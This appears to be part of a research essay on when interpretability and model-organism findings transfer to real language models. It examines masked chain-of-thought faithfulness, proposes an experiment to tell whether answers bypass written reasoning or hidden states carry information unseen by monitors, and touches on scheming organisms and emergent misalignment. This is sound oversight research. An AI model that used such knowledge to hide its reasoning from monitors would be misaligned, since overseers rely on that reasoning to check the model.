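Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about how networks work, grades each claim on five kinds of validity and treats it as only as strong as its weakest grade. Its *Case Study* of superposition sensibly rates the idea as validated in toy models but only "proposed" to "causally suggestive" in real ones. It also identifies missing evidence that would be useful, such as how much progressively strengthening one feature in a real model disturbs others.

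The framework has no named author, and its grades need careful interpretation. It rates the toy models' external validity as strong, largely because interventions inside them had the expected effects. But external validity usually means that a result holds in other systems, which those interventions do not show. The weakest-link rule is also too strict for a possibility claim. The verdict covers only storing features in superposition, not computing with them.

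### The main cases

Each row of the table below states a claim about a target, as test 1 requires. A plus means the result supports the claim, and a minus means it counts against the claim. A ± means the evidence is mixed or disputed, a question mark means the test is still open, and a dash means the test does not apply.

| Claim | 2. Design | 3. Leaks | 4. Sweep | 5. Other builds | 6. Normality | 7. Prediction |
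|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models learn from prompts by gradient descent | ± | – | − | − | – | − |
| The original 50-neuron network shares neurons between functions | − | – | − | ? | – | – |
| Large models compute in superposition as the repaired network does | + | – | ± | − | – | ? |
| Language models cannot combine two facts silently | + | – | + | − | ? | − |
| Ordinary transformers add by the Pizza algorithm | + | – | ± | ± | – | ± |
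| GPT-2-sized models need little pre-caching | + | – | ? | ? | + | + |
| Narrow bad advice misaligns models broadly | + | – | + | + | ± | ? |
| Full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns models as often as rank 1 does | + | – | − | ± | ? | − |
| Named concepts alone determine a concept model's answers | + | − | − | ? | – | – |
| Dense models use the circuits of sparse ones | ± | – | ? | ? | ± | + |
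| Auditing tools that work on organisms work on natural hidden behaviours | + | – | ± | − | − | ? |
| Ordinary reasoning models answer through their written reasoning, as masked ones do | − | − | ± | ? | + | ? |

The pluses in a table row can't be added up into a score, because one failed prediction about the target can outweigh all the earlier results. The claim about combining two facts passed the sweep and was still wrong. The claim about bad advice has the best record of those not yet tested on a naturally trained model.

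### A model that has to answer through its reasoning

CASE, in the last row, uses a mask to stop the answer from attending to the question, and seems to show that answers can depend on the reasoning. What can a developer who monitors chains of thought conclude from this about a reasoning model without a mask?

If the target is the masked model itself, because the developer plans to deploy it, no transfer is necessary and the main concern is leaks. The results also support a possibility claim, that models with seven or eight billion weights can answer most school science questions correctly without looking back at the question. They do not support the claim that ordinary reasoning models work this way. Figures that Wang and colleagues report for ARC-Easy, before and after they applied CASE, illustrate the problem:

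| Model | Answers changed by replacing the reasoning with dots: before | After | Answers changed by changing the question: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2% | 63.6% | 35.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 59.0% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.8% | 69.2% | 42.6% | 1.4% |

Before CASE, the models differed greatly in how much they depended on their reasoning, but afterwards they were nearly alike. The mask therefore removed the difference a developer would want to know about. The unmasked figures are more informative, and they suggest that all three models used the question directly even when complete reasoning was available.

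Under Test 2, Wang and colleagues' results on new questions are also not good evidence of generality. They fine-tuned models on one set of questions and tested them on another. Across six such combinations, the combined faithfulness score averaged 0.650 with CASE and 0.366 for the original models. But the mask was also in place for the new questions, so much of the improvement had to carry over.

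Studies of unmasked models also find large differences. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any text in that position. The content made a difference of 0 to 6 percentage points in Qwen3-0.6B, 7 to 15 in Qwen3-8B and 7 to 19 in DeepSeek-R1. At the final answer token, an average of 29% of attention went to the reasoning and 71% to the question. Attention shares don't show how much the model relies on each, but they are a further reason to doubt that a model whose answer tokens cannot attend to the question is typical.

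### An experiment that would decide

The question can affect an unmasked model's answer in three ways: directly, through the hidden states at the reasoning positions, and through the written text. Wang and colleagues changed the question while keeping the text, which alters the first two effects together. A better experiment would separate those two effects.

The experimenter starts with a reasoning model from an ordinary training pipeline and pairs of questions, z and z′, that have the same form but different answers. The answers should be free-form numbers, so that no list of options reveals them. The model writes reasoning x for z and x′ for z′. The experimenter then has the model process x once after z and once after z′, and stores the attention keys and values from both runs. The answer tokens can then attend to the question from one run and the reasoning from the other.

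Let f(a, b, t) be the probability that the model gives the right answer to z when the answer tokens can see question a, the model had question b in view as it processed the reasoning, and the text is t. The three effects are

- Direct: D = f(z, z, x) − f(z′, z, x)
- Hidden: H = f(z, z, x) − f(z, z′, x)
- Text: T = f(z, z, x) − f(z, z, x′)

The experimenter should measure all eight combinations, because the direct view and the hidden states may each be enough without the other. In that case, D and H will both be near zero, and the effect will appear only when both routes change.

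With the mask on in CASE, changing the question can affect the answer only through the hidden states, apart from anything that shows in the answer options. Changing the question changed at most 1.4% of answers on ARC-Easy. If the masked models are a good guide, H should also be small in an unmasked model on questions of similar difficulty, and D should account for nearly all of the 36% to 43% in the table.

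If D and H are both small and T is large, the written reasoning determines the answer, and the conclusion from the masked model also holds for ordinary models. If only D is large, ordinary models bypass their written reasoning, but a mask would prevent this. If H is large, the hidden states contain information that a reader of the text cannot see, and a mask would not remove it.

Reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, which the model may simply copy, so the experimenter should also run every condition with the reasoning cut off before the answer. The questions should include some that the model can answer without reasoning and some that it can't. A thousand questions per condition would keep the standard error of each accuracy figure below 1.6 percentage points.

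A constraint sweep would connect the two kinds of model. The sweep that Wang and colleagues ran on true-or-false questions is hard to interpret, because the mask also hid the statement to be judged. Swapping in reasoning for a different answer changed 99.2% of answers with no masking but only 74.6% with full masking, although a masked model should depend on its reasoning more. It would be cleaner to weaken attention to the whole question evenly, by subtracting a constant λ from every score between an answer token i and a question token j:

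a_ij ∝ exp(s_ij − λ)

At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and as λ grows the constraint approaches the full mask. If accuracy and the text effect T change smoothly with λ, the masked model is an extreme version of the ordinary one. A sudden jump would suggest that the model switches to a different way of answering.

The techniques for this experiment exist, since Baherwani and colleagues have already used masks to close off one region at a time in an ordinary model. Even a clear result would apply only to the models and tasks tested. It would not show how a model behaves when it has a reason to hide something, because none of these questions give it one.

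### Objections

Researchers often cannot run test 7 because the natural case, such as a scheming model, does not exist yet. The other tests can still reject a finding, and a safety argument may need only a claim that something is possible. Biologists have a similar problem when they cannot experiment on humans. Athéa and Heck report that biologists then treat a mechanism as better supported if it appears in several other species. Agreement across AI model organisms is weaker evidence than agreement across species, because researchers build the models to illustrate a hypothesis. But unlike biologists, AI researchers can rerun a realistic training process with one plausible detail changed, as in Ward's natural organisms.

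A second objection is that a sweep changes more than the constraint. Raising an adapter's rank adds capacity and alters the course of training, and removing a mask changes which solutions are easy to learn. Similarly, when biologists edit one gene in an animal, other genes may become more or less active in response, so the result reflects both changes. Experimenters can use controls to help separate the causes, such as comparing models with equal loss or blocking the same number of connections at random. But deciding whether to transfer a finding often doesn't require separating them. If a result disappears when the constraint does, it probably won't appear in a target without the constraint, whichever side effect was responsible. The objection is stronger when the result survives, because extra capacity might have produced the same behaviour by another mechanism.

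The tests can also take more resources than the original study. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 organisms and another 96 by distillation to compare ways of building three quirks, which few teams could do for every result. But tests 1 and 2 take almost no resources, and a researcher can stop at the first decisive failure. Some substitutes are also less demanding, such as distillation in place of integrated training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* notes that alignment training, model organisms and many toy models all use supervised fine-tuning, so trying a lesson from one in another is relatively easy. The effort should depend on how the claim will be used. A toy model that suggests an idea for the next experiment needs little checking, while a result that a developer cites as a reason to release a model needs a great deal.

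### When an existence proof is enough

Some claims need no transfer. Adler and Shavit proved that a network can compute far more functions than it has neurons, and none of the seven tests could strengthen that proof. A single example is also enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. Llama 3 8B combined an invented fact with a real one, which shows that a model can do this, however unusual its training was.

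When the example is an experiment rather than a proof, researchers still have to show that it has the property it appears to have. The 50-neuron network was supposed to be an existence proof, but researchers needed tests 2 and 4 to discover that it was not computing what its score suggested. Conversely, a hundred model organisms that do not scheme would not prove that the next model won't.
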